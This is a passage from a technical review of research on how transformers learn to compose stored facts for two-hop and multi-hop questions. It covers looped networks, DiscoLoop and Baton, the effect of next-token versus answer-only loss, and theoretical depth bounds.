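In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (January 2026), He, Zhang and colleagues challenged the idea that delayed generalization and two-step reasoning go together. (This He is not the first author of *DiffER*.) They used looped transformers and the same kind of data. In the ordinary case, the network fitted its training data after about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps, it learned to produce the right bridge entity in its middle layers on out-of-distribution questions, but its answers settled only after a million steps.

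He and colleagues then added two-hop examples that paired each out-of-distribution fact with an in-distribution one, in both orders. Within 300,000 steps, the bridge entity was readable for every correct answer, so the network had reached the same solution without the long delay. They conclude that the two-step path forms early, from the in-distribution facts, and that grokking is the slow process of connecting the remaining facts to it.

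In another run, He and colleagues added the extra examples only for the second hop. Accuracy again rose long after the network had fitted its training data, which is the learning curve of grokking. But the logit lens did not show the bridge entity in the middle layers, and they call the result "fake" grokking.

The logit lens is weak evidence for the "fake" label. In one experiment by Ye and colleagues, a network first represented bridge entities in a readable form, then stopped doing so while its two-hop accuracy kept rising. The "fake" network may therefore contain a bridge entity that the logit lens can't read, and He and colleagues report no transplants that would settle whether it does. Their second piece of evidence comes from fine-tuning the networks on 2,000 new facts. The "fake" network memorized these facts but could not combine them with old ones, whereas networks with the readable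 bridge could do so immediately if the new fact came first.

Even those networks failed when the new fact was needed for the second hop. This doesn't fit well with the simple account of looping, in which a fact stored once should be available to both hops. The networks produced the right bridge entity but didn't find the new fact about it. He and colleagues conclude that new facts need either another long period of training or many more examples before the second hop can use them. The fix that Zhang and colleagues report may therefore depend on the facts being present throughout training.

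### Repairing the second hop without a loop

Venuto and Venuto left the architecture alone and changed the data. Besides the usual "Bob, birthplace", their eight-layer network read each fact a second time with a meaningless placeholder in front: "placeholder, Bob, birthplace". This moves "birthplace" to the third position, where it stands in a two-hop question, and puts Bob's name in the second, where the network would otherwise compute the bridge entity. The training data also contained two-hop examples, but only for in-distribution facts. (This is the network that had scored zero when it got identity bridges in place of two-hop examples.)

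On questions built from two out-of-distribution facts, accuracy rose after the usual delay and reached 100%, but it stayed near zero without the placeholder sentences. This result shows that Ye and colleagues were too strict in concluding that a fact must appear as the second hop of a training question before the network can use it there. A single fact in the right position can be enough, and a standard transformer needs no loop.

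Generalization depended on which facts the placeholder sentences covered, as well as on position. When they covered only the out-of-distribution facts, the network failed on those facts again. This fits the explanation by Zhang and colleagues, because the lower layers can still look up Bob's birthplace before the upper layers are involved, wherever his name appears. When the sentences covered all the in-distribution facts and some of the out-of-distribution facts, the network generalized partially. Without any two-hop examples, it failed on both kinds of question.

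It is less clear why the in-distribution facts have to appear in the new format too. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the shared format connects the two groups of facts. Possibly, the upper layers already hold the in-distribution facts for use as second hops, so the easiest way to answer a placeholder sentence is to look up the answer there. The out-of-distribution facts would then end up in those layers too. Venuto and Venuto didn't examine the network's internal states, so this remains a guess.

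The main dataset was also small and dense, with 200 entities and 20 relations. On the full set of 2,000 entities and 200 relations, out-of-distribution accuracy had risen but was still below 100% when training stopped. Adding placeholder sentences for only some of the out-of-distribution facts had no effect on the full set.

### Longer chains need more examples and more layers

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) extended the task to three and four hops. They trained a 12-layer network on facts about 500 people with 20 relations and on questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" All the questions started from the same 100 people. They tried different numbers of training questions, and the table shows the smallest that brought accuracy on new questions above 80%.

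| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 or fewer | 50% or less |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

Each added hop requires more training examples because it multiplies the number of relation combinations by twenty. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation for each of the first two hops, the network learned four-hop questions from 20,000 examples. Teaching the easier questions first cut the number of four-hop examples needed from two million to 100,000, although the network then also needed two-hop and three-hop examples.

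Inside the four-hop network, replacing the first bridge entity affected the answer mainly in layer 1, the second in layers 2 and 3, and later ones higher up. So the network looks up one entity after another, and it should need more layers for longer chains. Yao and colleagues checked this on a smaller dataset, using amounts of data on which 12 layers succeed:

| Hops | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
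|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| 3 | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

One layer per hop was not enough in practice, even for two hops. These were preliminary runs with unchanged training settings, so the shallow networks might do better with more data or longer training.

Yao and colleagues also prove a lower bound on depth, but it is much too weak to explain the table. For some sets of relations, and if attention doesn't depend on which person the question is about, a network needs at least

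L ≥ k / (8pdH)

layers to answer k-hop questions, where p is the number of bits of precision, d the width and H the number of attention heads. With 16 bits, a width of 768 and 12 heads, the denominator is about 1.2 million. The theorem would therefore not rule out a single layer until the question had more than a million hops.

### What a single layer cannot represent

A single layer can answer two-hop questions correctly if it stores the answers themselves. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) prove in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* that one layer can recall any set of single facts when each subject's embedding contains all of its answers and the feed-forward part selects the one that the relation asks for. The embedding's size only has to grow with the number of relations times the logarithm of the number of subjects. In principle, a subject's embedding could also contain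 an answer for every *pair* of relations. With 20 relations, it would need 400 of these answers instead of 20, and training would have to supply each one somehow.

For longer questions, Ravfogel and colleagues construct networks that use one layer per hop to answer immediately. If the network can write out the intermediate steps first, one layer is enough for any number of hops. They also prove that a network answering in a single pass must have either large embeddings or many other weights. This bound applies to the network's total size, so it doesn't show that the extra layers are necessary.

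A one-layer transformer can't contain the circuit that Wang and colleagues found. Attention in the first layer reads only the original embeddings, so the position of "birthplace" can't read a vector for Bob that is still being computed at the position of "husband". Only a later layer can read it. The explanation by Zhang and colleagues, that the upper layers lack a copy of the fact, can't apply to a one-layer model either, because it has no upper layers.

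The one-layer model of Zhu and colleagues and the eight-layer networks therefore fail on the same questions for different reasons. The one-layer model can use its matrix Y only once. An eight-layer network can perform a second lookup, but the layers that perform it don't contain the fact it needs. Looping would also remove the one-layer model's limitation by letting it use Y again.

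## Do the results survive when a model is trained on every token?

Wang and colleagues and Ye and colleagues trained their networks to predict only the answer of each example. Controlled studies of two-hop questions usually use this *answer-only loss*, but language models learn with the *next-token loss*, which counts the prediction of every token. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested whether the difference matters. Their networks combined facts almost perfectly when trained only on the answer. With the next-token loss, one of these networks never learned to combine facts, and another learned to but then partly lost the ability.

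### What the next-token loss adds

Zhang and Chen wrote their facts in a small artificial language in which every name and every relation is one token. A two-hop sentence has eight tokens and so gives the network seven predictions to make:

| Text so far | Next token | Is it predictable? |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 's | Yes |
| Alice 's | husband | No, Alice has ten relations |
| Alice 's husband | 's | No, a single fact continues with "is" |
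| Alice 's husband 's | birthplace | No, Bob has ten relations |
| Alice 's husband 's birthplace | is | Yes |
| Alice 's husband 's birthplace is | Porto | Yes, from the two facts |
| Alice 's husband 's birthplace is Porto | . | Yes |

The answer-only loss uses only the prediction of "Porto". Three of the other predictions can't be made reliably from the text and the facts, but a network can still lower its loss on them by memorizing the training data. The training set contains a fifth of the possible two-hop sentences about the entities it covers, so on average only two of Bob's ten relations follow "Alice's husband's". Suppose these are "birthplace" and "employer", and each occurs once. A network that gives all ten relations equal probability has a loss of ln 10, or 2.3, at this position. If it memorizes the two that occur, the loss falls to ln 2, or 0.7. Which two occur is random, so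 memorizing them doesn't help with new questions.

### Passing the bridge entity on as a word

The task comes from *DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which uses two separate groups of 500 invented entities. The groups share 50 relations, and every entity is the subject of ten facts. The training data contain all 10,000 single facts from both groups, plus 10,000 two-hop examples about the first group only. In-distribution questions are new two-hop questions about the first group. Out-of-distribution questions are about the second group, whose members never appear in a two-hop training example. This is a stricter test than the one Wang and colleagues used, where both kinds of fact involved the same entities.

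Fu and colleagues used the answer-only loss and first tested a looped transformer that made two passes. It answered 71.1% of the in-distribution questions correctly, but only 8.3% of the out-of-distribution ones. The first pass worked on both kinds of question, giving the correct bridge entity a probability of almost 1. But the internal vector that encoded Bob had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the embedding of "Bob", which the layers receive when his name is in the input.

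Without retraining the network, they then took the token this vector made most likely and mixed its embedding into the vector between the two passes. When the embedding made up 10% of the mixture, out-of-distribution accuracy rose to 25.9%. At about 50%, accuracy on both kinds of question approached 100%. So the network had stored both facts where it could use them, and the only obstacle was the form in which the second pass received Bob.

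DiscoLoop builds this correction into the network. Between passes, it averages the embeddings of the possible tokens at each position, weighted by the network's predicted probabilities, and adds the result to the vector at that position. Fu and colleagues report near-perfect accuracy on both kinds of question, and about 95% on out-of-distribution questions in simple English sentences. On three-hop questions about the second group, DiscoLoop reached roughly 65%, while the plain looped network stayed near zero.

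They also pretrained a version with 440 million weights on 20 billion tokens of web text and mathematics. It averaged 50.5% on seven standard benchmarks, compared with 49.3% for a plain looped model. That was ordinary language-model training, but the benchmarks don't test whether a model can combine two stored facts.

### The Baton models

Zhang and Chen trained a plain looped transformer, an ordinary eight-layer transformer and DiscoLoop on their sentences. None of the three ever answered more than 1.2% of the out-of-distribution questions correctly with either loss. To compare the losses, they needed a network that succeeded with at least one of them, so they designed a family of looped transformers called Baton.

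Baton gives each position an extra *slot*, a vector that later positions can read. Between the two passes, the network fills each slot with the embedding of the token it predicts at that position. DiscoLoop also uses this embedding, but Baton keeps it separate from the running vector. If the first pass predicts "Bob" as Alice's husband, the second pass can read the embedding of "Bob" from a slot, much as if the name had been in the sentence.

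The variants differ in where the prediction for the slot comes from. Baton-H uses the network's ordinary next-token prediction. Baton-Q₀ uses a separate set of vectors that start from the embedding of "is", which makes them suited to completing "Alice's husband is". The loss excludes their predictions. Baton-Q is similar but fills the slot one position earlier. The table gives the average accuracy on out-of-distribution questions, both at its peak and over the last 500 of 3,000 passes through the data.

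| Model | Answer-only: peak | Answer-only: end | Next-token: peak | Next-token: end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baton-H | 100% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Baton-Q₀ | 99% | 99% | 78% | 49% |
| Baton-Q | 85% | 29% | 69% | 12% |

Baton-H fails with the next-token loss because it has to compute "Bob" at the position after "Alice 's husband 's", where that loss trains it to predict "birthplace". The answer-only loss avoids this conflict because it doesn't train the model to predict anything at that position.

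Baton-Q₀'s runs varied considerably around their average. With the next-token loss, four of the six peaked between 89% and 98% and then declined, while the other two never got much beyond 50%. Stopping training at the right moment would preserve much of the ability, but choosing that moment requires testing on out-of-distribution questions.

Ordinary transformers fail on such questions whichever loss is used. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found the same failure in more natural text. They pretrained GPT-2 models on biographies of 100,000 invented people and added two-hop sentences about some of them. After fine-tuning, the best model correctly answered 76% of two-hop questions about people who had appeared in those sentences but not in the fine-tuning data. For people who had appeared only in plain biographies, it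 recalled 82% of the single facts but correctly answered about 1% of the two-hop questions.

### Three conditions for combining facts

Zhang and Chen propose that a network can answer out-of-distribution questions when three conditions hold. Both hops must use the computation that recalls single facts. The bridge entity must enter the second hop as its token embedding. The position that gives the answer must not be able to read an answer the network already computed in the first pass.

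The last condition is the least obvious. In a sentence such as "Bob's birthplace is Porto", Baton-Q finds "Porto" in the first pass and writes it into a slot that the answer position can read, so the second pass only has to copy it. For the second group of entities, only single facts train the second pass to look anything up, and that training stops once it copies the answers instead. Zhang and Chen measured the copying by writing a wrong answer into the slot. With the answer-only loss, 32% of the network's answers about the second group matched the slot early in training, and 99% did at the end. None of its answers about the first group did, because the two-hop examples still required the second pass to look facts up.

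For each condition, they changed one Baton model and left everything else alone:

| Condition | Model and change | Peak accuracy | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same computation for both hops | Baton-H, next-token loss: stop training it to predict "birthplace" after "Alice 's husband 's" | 0% → 93% | 0% → 6% |
| Bridge entity as an embedding | Baton-Q₀, answer-only loss: pass on the internal vector instead | 100% → 2% | 99% → 2% |
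| No copying of an earlier answer | Baton-Q, answer-only loss: hide the slot that holds the answer | 85% → 98% | 29% → 80% |

The embedding test is the most convincing, since Zhang and Chen predicted its result before they ran it. The first pass still found the right bridge entity for at least 99.9% of the questions, so only the form in which that entity was passed on can explain the collapse. The match between their conditions and the earlier failures is weaker evidence, because they worked out the conditions from those failures.

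Looped networks also do not always need to pass on an embedding. Earlier ones worked without doing so when the training data contained about 7 to 13 two-hop examples per single fact, whereas Zhang and Chen used two. When they doubled this to four, the plain looped network answered every in-distribution question under the answer-only loss but at most 7.2% of the out-of-distribution ones. Passing on an embedding may therefore make up for a shortage of examples. It also builds in the link between "Bob" as an answer and "Bob" as an input, which identity bridges supply through training.

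### Why DiscoLoop failed in the second study

The choice of loss isn't why DiscoLoop succeeded in one study and failed in the other. Zhang and Chen also ran DiscoLoop on the original three- and four-token format with the answer-only loss, and it still scored 0% on out-of-distribution questions. Changing the learning rate, weight decay and strength of the added embedding did not help.

Zhang and Chen traced the failure to copying. The network had memorized its two-hop examples in the first pass, and the second pass repeated whatever the first had produced. DiscoLoop adds the predicted embedding at every position, including the one that gives the answer. When Zhang and Chen replaced the embedding at the answer position with that of a wrong entity, the network answered every test question with that entity. When they replaced the bridge entity's embedding instead, almost no answers changed.

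They then retrained DiscoLoop without the added embedding at the answer position. Its two runs reached 97% and 100% on out-of-distribution questions, about what Fu and colleagues reported for the full design. This supports their main idea that the second pass needs the bridge entity as an embedding.

It is unclear how the original runs avoided the copying. Early in training, the network in those runs also memorized the two-hop examples in its first pass, but around epoch 500 it stopped answering them there, and test accuracy jumped. This change never happened in Zhang and Chen's runs of the full design. Fu and colleagues don't report the size of their model or all the training settings for this task, so the two studies may differ in a way that neither has identified.

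### Which part of the next-token loss does the damage?

Baton-Q₀ meets all three conditions with the next-token loss, yet its accuracy declines. To find out why, Zhang and Chen split the gradient at each unpredictable position into three parts. If q is the probability that the network gives a token, and y is 1 if that token comes next and 0 if it doesn't, the gradient for the token's logit is

q − y = (q − p_ref) + (p_ref − p_train) + (p_train − y).

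Here p_train is how often the token follows the same words in the training data, and p_ref is the best estimate that ignores which particular entities the text mentions. Take the text "Alice 's husband 's", followed in the data by "birthplace" once and "employer" once, and suppose the network currently gives "birthplace" a probability of 0.2. In a sentence where "birthplace" comes next, the three parts are:

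| Part | Value for "birthplace" | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| q − p_ref | 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 | Moves the network towards an even spread over Bob's relations |
| p_ref − p_train | 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 | Rewards memorizing which relations occur in the data |
| p_train − y | 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 | Depends on which sentence the network happens to be reading |

The total is −0.8, and a negative gradient raises the logit. The last part averages to zero over the training set, but it keeps moving the weights back and forth even after the network has fitted the data.

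Zhang and Chen removed parts of the gradient by changing the targets. Instead of training the network to predict "birthplace" with certainty, they trained it to give each relation its frequency in the data, or to give all ten relations the same probability. Baton-Q₀ then scored as follows on out-of-distribution questions:

| Target at the unpredictable positions | Peak | End |
|---|---|---|
| The actual next token | 78% | 49% |
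| Frequencies in the training data | 93% | 73% |
| An even spread | 93% | 58% |
| None (answer-only) | 99% | 99% |

The back-and-forth pushes therefore cause part of the decline in accuracy. The reward for memorizing does not seem to add to it, since removing that reward as well did not raise final accuracy. Accuracy declined even when the targets contained no chance patterns from the training data.

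With the even spread, they traced the decline to one target, the relation after "Alice 's husband 's". When they stopped training the network to predict it, accuracy ended at 99% or more in all six runs. When they added only this target to answer-only training, accuracy fell to 37% by the end. Ordinary text has many such positions, because a description of someone often leads straight into another fact about them. But with the actual next tokens as targets, removing the relation target raised final accuracy only from 49% to 61%, so other unpredictable positions must matter too.

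### What remains unexplained

The decline arises in the second pass, at the position that gives the answer, and it affects only questions about the second group. At the end of training, Baton-Q₀ still recalled every fact about that group, and in 17 of 18 runs it found the right bridge entity for at least 86% of the questions. Writing the correct bridge entity into the slot by hand raised accuracy by at most 18 percentage points. Zhang and Chen don't know how training the network to predict "birthplace" at one position spoils its use of "Bob" at another. Turning off weight decay, keeping the learning rate constant or taking smaller steps late in training reduced the decline in some runs, but none of these prevented it.

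The main results come from networks with absolute position embeddings. With rotary embeddings, which most current language models use, accuracy also fell under the answer-only loss. Baton-H dropped from a peak of 93% to 71%, and Baton-Q₀ from 99% to 82%. The three conditions don't account for this, and the next-token loss can't be the only cause of such declines. The next-token loss still lowered Baton-Q₀'s accuracy more, with a peak of 69% and a final value of 35%.

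These networks are also very small and were trained on the same 20,000 sentences 3,000 times. Language models are usually trained on most of their text only a few times, so they may never reach the stage at which Baton declines, or even the stage at which it succeeds.

### What the extra targets would do to the one-layer theories

The one-layer theories also use the answer-only loss. Zhu and colleagues compute the loss only on the last token of each sentence, and Xu and colleagues give each prompt a single target. The model in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* can't output a relation, so it can't predict "birthplace" after "Bob".

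The reversal curse should persist when a model is trained on every token, although the argument for it needs adjusting. If every sentence ends with a full stop, a model trained on "Alice's husband is Bob." has to predict the full stop after "Bob". In a one-layer model with a residual connection, learning this changes Bob's row, which stays at zero in the original proof. But the change raises the score of the full stop and lowers the scores of all other tokens, including Alice, so the reversed fact becomes slightly less likely. Training on every token would help only if the text mentioned Alice after Bob.

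Training on every token is a bigger problem for the proofs that identity bridges work, because they assume that the model can rank the right output first for every training input. In the row-adding model, the identity bridge requires "Bob" after the input "Bob". With the next-token loss, the fact about Bob's birthplace would require "birthplace" after the same input, and no weights can rank both first. Xu and colleagues avoid this conflict by giving the identity bridge its own relation token, but then two different relations can follow "Bob", and the model can't predict which. The theorems would not apply in either case. Training GPT-2 on the same facts and identity bridges, once with the next-token loss and once with the answer-only loss, would show whether identity bridges depend on the answer-only loss to work.

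The same comparison on reversed facts would show whether the choice of loss explains why Wang and Sun's transformers learned to reverse stored facts while those of Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues did not.

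## How far has the theory been extended beyond one layer?

In a deep network, the gradient for each layer depends on the current weights of all the others. No one seems to have proved yet when a transformer with several layers, trained in the ordinary way, will learn reversed or two-hop facts. Theorists have proved narrower results by simplifying the network, the task or the training enough to track each layer separately.

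### Alignment in a deep linear network

In the one-layer theorems of Xu and colleagues, identity bridges make the vectors for Alice and Bob nearly parallel. To study the same effect across many layers, they used a *deep linear network*, which multiplies an input vector x by one matrix after another:

f(x) = W_L ⋯ W₂W₁x

The inputs are at right angles to one another, and only a few share any given label. In the family example, "Alice, husband" and Bob's identity bridge would both be inputs labeled "Bob". Every matrix starts as the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, and gradient descent then trains the layers one at a time.

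Theorem 6 compares two inputs with the same label. With high probability, their cosine similarity falls by at most an amount of order d^−0.1 (ignoring logarithms) from one layer to the next, where d is the dimension of the vectors. By the second-to-last layer, the similarity is above a positive constant.

The vectors become more alike because each trained layer adds a little of the right answer's direction to both. Suppose each layer of a ten-layer network adds a tenth of a unit vector pointing towards "Bob". Two inputs that started at right angles would then have a similarity of about 0.01 after one layer, 0.20 after five and 0.45 after nine. A deeper network would not necessarily end up with more alignment, because each layer's training time in the theorem is inversely proportional to the number of layers, so the same total training time is spread over more layers.

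The theorem guarantees very little at realistic sizes. For 768-dimensional vectors, d^−0.1 is about 0.5, so the similarity could fall by that much at every layer without contradicting the theorem. The GPT-2 measurements, which show similarity rising from layer to layer, are better evidence.

A more basic problem is that the network is linear. The product of several matrices is just another matrix, so a deep linear network can't compute anything that a single layer couldn't. If its input is the sum of the vectors for "Alice", "husband" and "birthplace", its output is the sum of each word's contribution, as in the one-layer model that adds up rows. "Husband" therefore shifts the scores by the same amount for Alice as for Diana. A real transformer can avoid this limit because its feed-forward layers are nonlinear and its attention weights depend on the words in the prompt. Xu and colleagues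 call the result a "stylized multi-layer illustration".

### The first steps of training

Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, kept attention and trained all the layers together on ordinary text with the next-token loss. Their model has no feed-forward layers, but the main restriction is that their analysis covers only the start of training. When the weights are still close to zero, one term of the gradient outweighs the rest, and they could calculate this *leading term* from the statistics of the text.

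| Weights | Growth with the number of steps, s | Statistics they reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Output matrix | s | Which word directly follows which |
| Value matrices | s² | The same, combined with which words appear earlier in the text |
| Attention matrices | s⁴ | How well one word predicts what will follow another |

For the output matrix, the entry that links word i to word j is proportional to

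P(i) · P(j | i) − P(i)/M,

where P(i) is the frequency of i, P(j | i) is how often j comes next, and M is the vocabulary size. The entry from j to i depends on the opposite word order. Im and colleagues studied word associations in general, such as "fish" and "pond", not reversed facts. But their formulas suggest that a network with several layers also begins by learning links in the order in which the words appear.

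The formulas are the same for every layer, but in the circuit that Wang and colleagues found for two-hop questions, the lower and upper layers do different jobs. That circuit must therefore develop later, after the layers have begun to differ.

The theorem covers a very short period. It requires

s ≤ (1/η) · min(5/(8√T), 1/(12L)),

where η is the learning rate, T is the length of the text and L is the number of layers. For the three-layer network in their main experiment, with texts of 200 words and a learning rate of 0.005, that comes to five steps. The theorem also requires L to be at most √T/4, so a 24-layer network would need texts of at least 9,216 tokens.

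In practice, the match lasted much longer. When Im and colleagues trained the three-layer network on simple children's stories, its weights had a cosine similarity of more than 0.998 with the predicted weights throughout 100 passes over the data. With a learning rate ten times higher, the similarity was still above 0.7 after 100 passes. By then the loss had fallen to 5.35 from 8.00, the loss from guessing uniformly among 3,000 words.

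The theory was also tested on Pythia-1.4B, a 24-layer language model with saved versions from throughout its training. Because Pythia has feed-forward layers, the test compared correlations between words instead of weights. Agreement with the theory was strong at first in nearly every layer, then weakened over the first few hundred steps, starting with the lower layers. The eight-layer networks that learned two-hop questions took hundreds of thousands of steps, so the theory describes the state from which such learning begins, but not how a network learns to combine facts.

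### Learning one layer at a time

*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof for a task with several steps. A network receives n inputs, each either 1 or −1, and has to output the product of k of them without being told which k. It can multiply the right inputs in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on. With k = 16, this takes four rounds, leaving 8, 4, 2 and finally 1 product. A network with one layer per round could do this in a single pass.

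Gradient descent can't find this solution from the final answers alone, unless the number of examples grows faster than any fixed power of n. Huang and colleagues therefore first show the network all the intermediate products, as in a written chain of thought, then blank them out one round at a time until only the final answer is left to predict. According to their Theorem 1, a network with log₂ k layers learns the task in log₂ k stages, with slightly more than n² examples per stage. It then gives almost exactly the right answer without writing out the intermediate products.

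To prove this, they built much of the solution into the network:

| Part of the network | Treatment in the proof |
|---|---|
| Attention weights | Trained, then rounded to whole numbers |
| Value and output matrices | Fixed |
| Feed-forward layer | Replaced by a function that turns the average of two inputs into their product |
| Which layer writes to which position | Fixed to match the rounds |
| Which positions each product can attend to | Restricted to earlier rounds |

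The replacement function works because the average of 1 and −1 is 0, while the average of two equal inputs is 1 or −1. It only has to map 0 to −1, and both 1 and −1 to 1. The model then only has to learn which two earlier values to combine at each position.

The rounding also keeps the layers from interfering. Once a layer has learned its round, its later gradients are so small that rounding cancels them, and its weights stay fixed while the next layer learns. So the proof can treat the deep network as a series of one-layer problems. In an experiment with 30 inputs, 16 of which mattered, a four-layer network of this design reached 100% accuracy, and each layer attended to the right pairs.

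A similar curriculum for two-hop questions would first include Bob's name between the question and the answer, then blank it out. The proof makes it more plausible that a network could learn to take that step internally. But in the puzzle, the same k positions matter in training and testing, and only their values change. The theorem doesn't cover the harder case where a network must use a fact as a second hop after seeing it only on its own.

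### Two hops through facts in the prompt

Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, trained a three-layer transformer, worked out how it solved its task, and then built a much simpler model of its training. Each prompt contained five chains, each made of two pairs such as "Alice Bob" and "Bob Porto". The prompt mixed the pairs from different chains together and ended by repeating the first name of one chain. All the facts were in the prompt, and the names were reassigned for every prompt, so the network had to learn how to find facts rather than store them.

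For the first 400 steps or so, the network learned to guess among the five possible end points. To tell Porto from Bob, it used the fact that Bob appears twice, once after another name and once before one. The second appearance cancelled the first, so only the names at the ends of chains kept a high score. Then, around step 800, accuracy suddenly rose to nearly 100%. By that time, the network had learned to use one layer for each of these steps:

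1. Each name copies the name before it, so Bob's position now also contains "Alice", and Porto's contains "Bob".
2. The final "Alice" finds the position that contains a copy of "Alice", and takes "Bob" from it.
3. It then finds the position that contains a copy of "Bob", and takes "Porto" from it.

Removing the feed-forward layers from the trained network made almost no difference.

To explain the sudden jump, Guo and colleagues reduced the network to three numbers, α, β and γ, which set the strength of the three steps. The attention paid to the right position in each step is

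w₁ = S(α, N)  w₂ = S(βw₁, 2N)  w₃ = S(γw₁w₂, 2N),

where S(u, m) = eᵘ/(eᵘ + m) and N is the length of the prompt. With N = 23 and all three numbers at zero, w₁ is 1/24 and w₂ is 1/47. Their product is less than a thousandth, so raising γ has hardly any effect until the first two steps work better. Each improvement then makes the others more useful, and all three numbers shoot up together.

In a simulation, the loss of this model stayed flat for about 1,000 steps and then dropped sharply. Guo and colleagues had deliberately left out the guessing method, and the model didn't show the transformer's gradual early progress. This supports their view that guessing caused the early progress and the three-step lookup caused the later sudden improvement. But because they built the lookup into the model, the simulation can't explain why the transformer learned that method rather than another.

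Guo and colleagues then tested Llama 2, with 7 billion weights, on short passages about invented names. When the prompt contained a second, irrelevant chain, the probability of the right answer fell by half, and the model gave the end points of the two chains about equal probability. They predicted that fine-tuning would teach the model a lookup that works with any number of chains. After training on 1,000 prompts with one irrelevant chain each, the model also did well on prompts with four. The results matched the prediction, but they measured only the model's answers, so it may have matched the names without using the predicted lookup.

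These results don't explain why models fail out of distribution on stored facts, because here the third layer can read Bob's birthplace from the prompt and doesn't need a stored copy.

A single layer has a different difficulty with facts given in the prompt. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) consider a prompt that lists M links between points and then names one point with exactly one outgoing link. The network has to output the point that link leads to. In a one-layer transformer, nothing at Bob's position records that "Alice" came just before it, so the last position can't pick out the right link and has to take in information about all of them. Ma and Sojoudi prove that the product of the number of attention heads, the width and the bits of precision must then grow at least in proportion to M. A two-layer network avoids this by first copying the previous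 name, as the three-layer network did. So a model may need a second layer to read a fact efficiently from the prompt, even though one layer is enough to recall a stored fact.

Ma and Sojoudi also prove that a two-layer transformer trained by gradient descent with infinitely small steps can learn to search for a path through such links, including links it has never seen. The network tries one link after another, backs out of dead ends and writes down each step of the search. The proof depends on carefully balanced training data, and because the network writes down each step, it never has to make two hops in a single pass.

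### How many layers does each extra hop need?

The lookup that Guo and colleagues found needs k + 1 layers for k hops. When the facts are in the prompt, a faster method can double the distance with each layer. If Alice's position already holds the name two links ahead, and that name's position holds the name two links further on, one more layer can connect Alice to the name four links ahead. Guo and colleagues cite an earlier proof that the number of layers needs to grow only with the logarithm of k. Ma and Sojoudi use doubling to construct networks with L layers that look 1 + 2^(L−3) links ahead, which is 2 links for three layers and 129 for ten. However, the network that Guo and colleagues trained learned to take one hop per layer instead of doubling.

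Doubling is harder with stored facts, because the intermediate people have no positions of their own in a question such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" A network could combine "teacher" and "instructor" before it reached "Jennifer", but it would then have to represent an answer for every person. The four-hop network of Yao and colleagues instead looked up its bridge entities one after another, all at the last position before the answer. Their lower bound on depth grows in proportion to the number of hops, but it covers only the worst case, and some sets of relations need fewer layers.

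Besides having enough layers, the network must store the facts where each hop can use them. Ravfogel and colleagues calculate the size this requires for N people and R relations. The sizes below leave out constant factors.

| Method | Layers | Embedding size | Feed-forward width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up each hop in turn | k | k + log N + log R | NR |
| Store every possible answer in the subject's embedding | k | Rᵏ log N + k | Rᵏ log N |
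| Write out the intermediate steps | 1 | R log N + k | R log N |

In the first method, every layer contains a table of all the facts. According to Wang and colleagues, their eight-layer network failed on out-of-distribution questions because its upper layers had no copy of the second fact. The second method avoids these tables, but to answer four-hop questions with 20 relations, it needs room for 160,000 answers per person.

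The lower bound that Ravfogel and colleagues prove for single-pass methods does not constrain networks at the scale of the experiments. For 500 people and 20 relations, as in the data of Yao and colleagues, the bound is about 71,000 bits minus the capacity of the embeddings. With 768 numbers of 16 bits per person, the embeddings hold about 6 million bits, so the bound is negative and puts no constraint on the other weights. The evidence that networks of this size need more layers for longer chains therefore comes from training them, not from the theorems.

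## Do pretrained language models behave as the toy models predict?

A pretrained model's training data already contains an enormous number of real facts, in varied wordings and often in both orders, which makes the model's successes hard to interpret. A model that names the birthplace of a novel's author may have chained two facts, or the novel and the city may have appeared in the same paragraph of its training data. To rule out the second explanation, researchers teach the model invented facts, or combine real facts that nobody is likely to have combined before.

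### Teaching a model two new facts

Balesni and colleagues' fine-tuned models could not name the birthplace of an invented person's spouse, even though their training data included two-hop examples. The researchers invented 693 chains of a person, a spouse and a birth city. For 450 chains, the training data contained the two single facts and the two-hop question, answered once immediately and once with the steps written out. For the other 243, it contained only the single facts. Each fact and each answered question appeared in thirty paraphrases, for a total of 68,580 examples.

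Even so, all four models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o) stayed at chance on questions about the 243 test chains when they had to answer immediately. In Llama and Qwen, the loss on the right city was nearly the same as on a city from another test question, so these two models had not formed even a weak link.

A model can use a fact for the second hop only if the fact is stored in a layer after the first lookup. Balesni and colleagues then tried to create this order by training layers 0 to 12 of Llama on the marriages, layers 12 to 24 on the birthplaces, and finally all the layers on two-hop questions. This barely lowered the test loss. They had already doubted that storage order was the whole problem, because facts stored in random layers would be in the right order about half the time, which would give an accuracy of around 50%.

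They also added a term to the loss that pushed Llama to represent the spouse at layer 10, right after the words describing that person. One version trained the internal vector to predict the spouse's name, and another pulled it towards the name's embedding. Llama learned to do this for the training questions but not for the test questions, so the experiment can't show whether a second lookup would have worked with the spouse represented. In Fu and colleagues' small looped networks, supplying the bridge entity's embedding did make the second lookup work.

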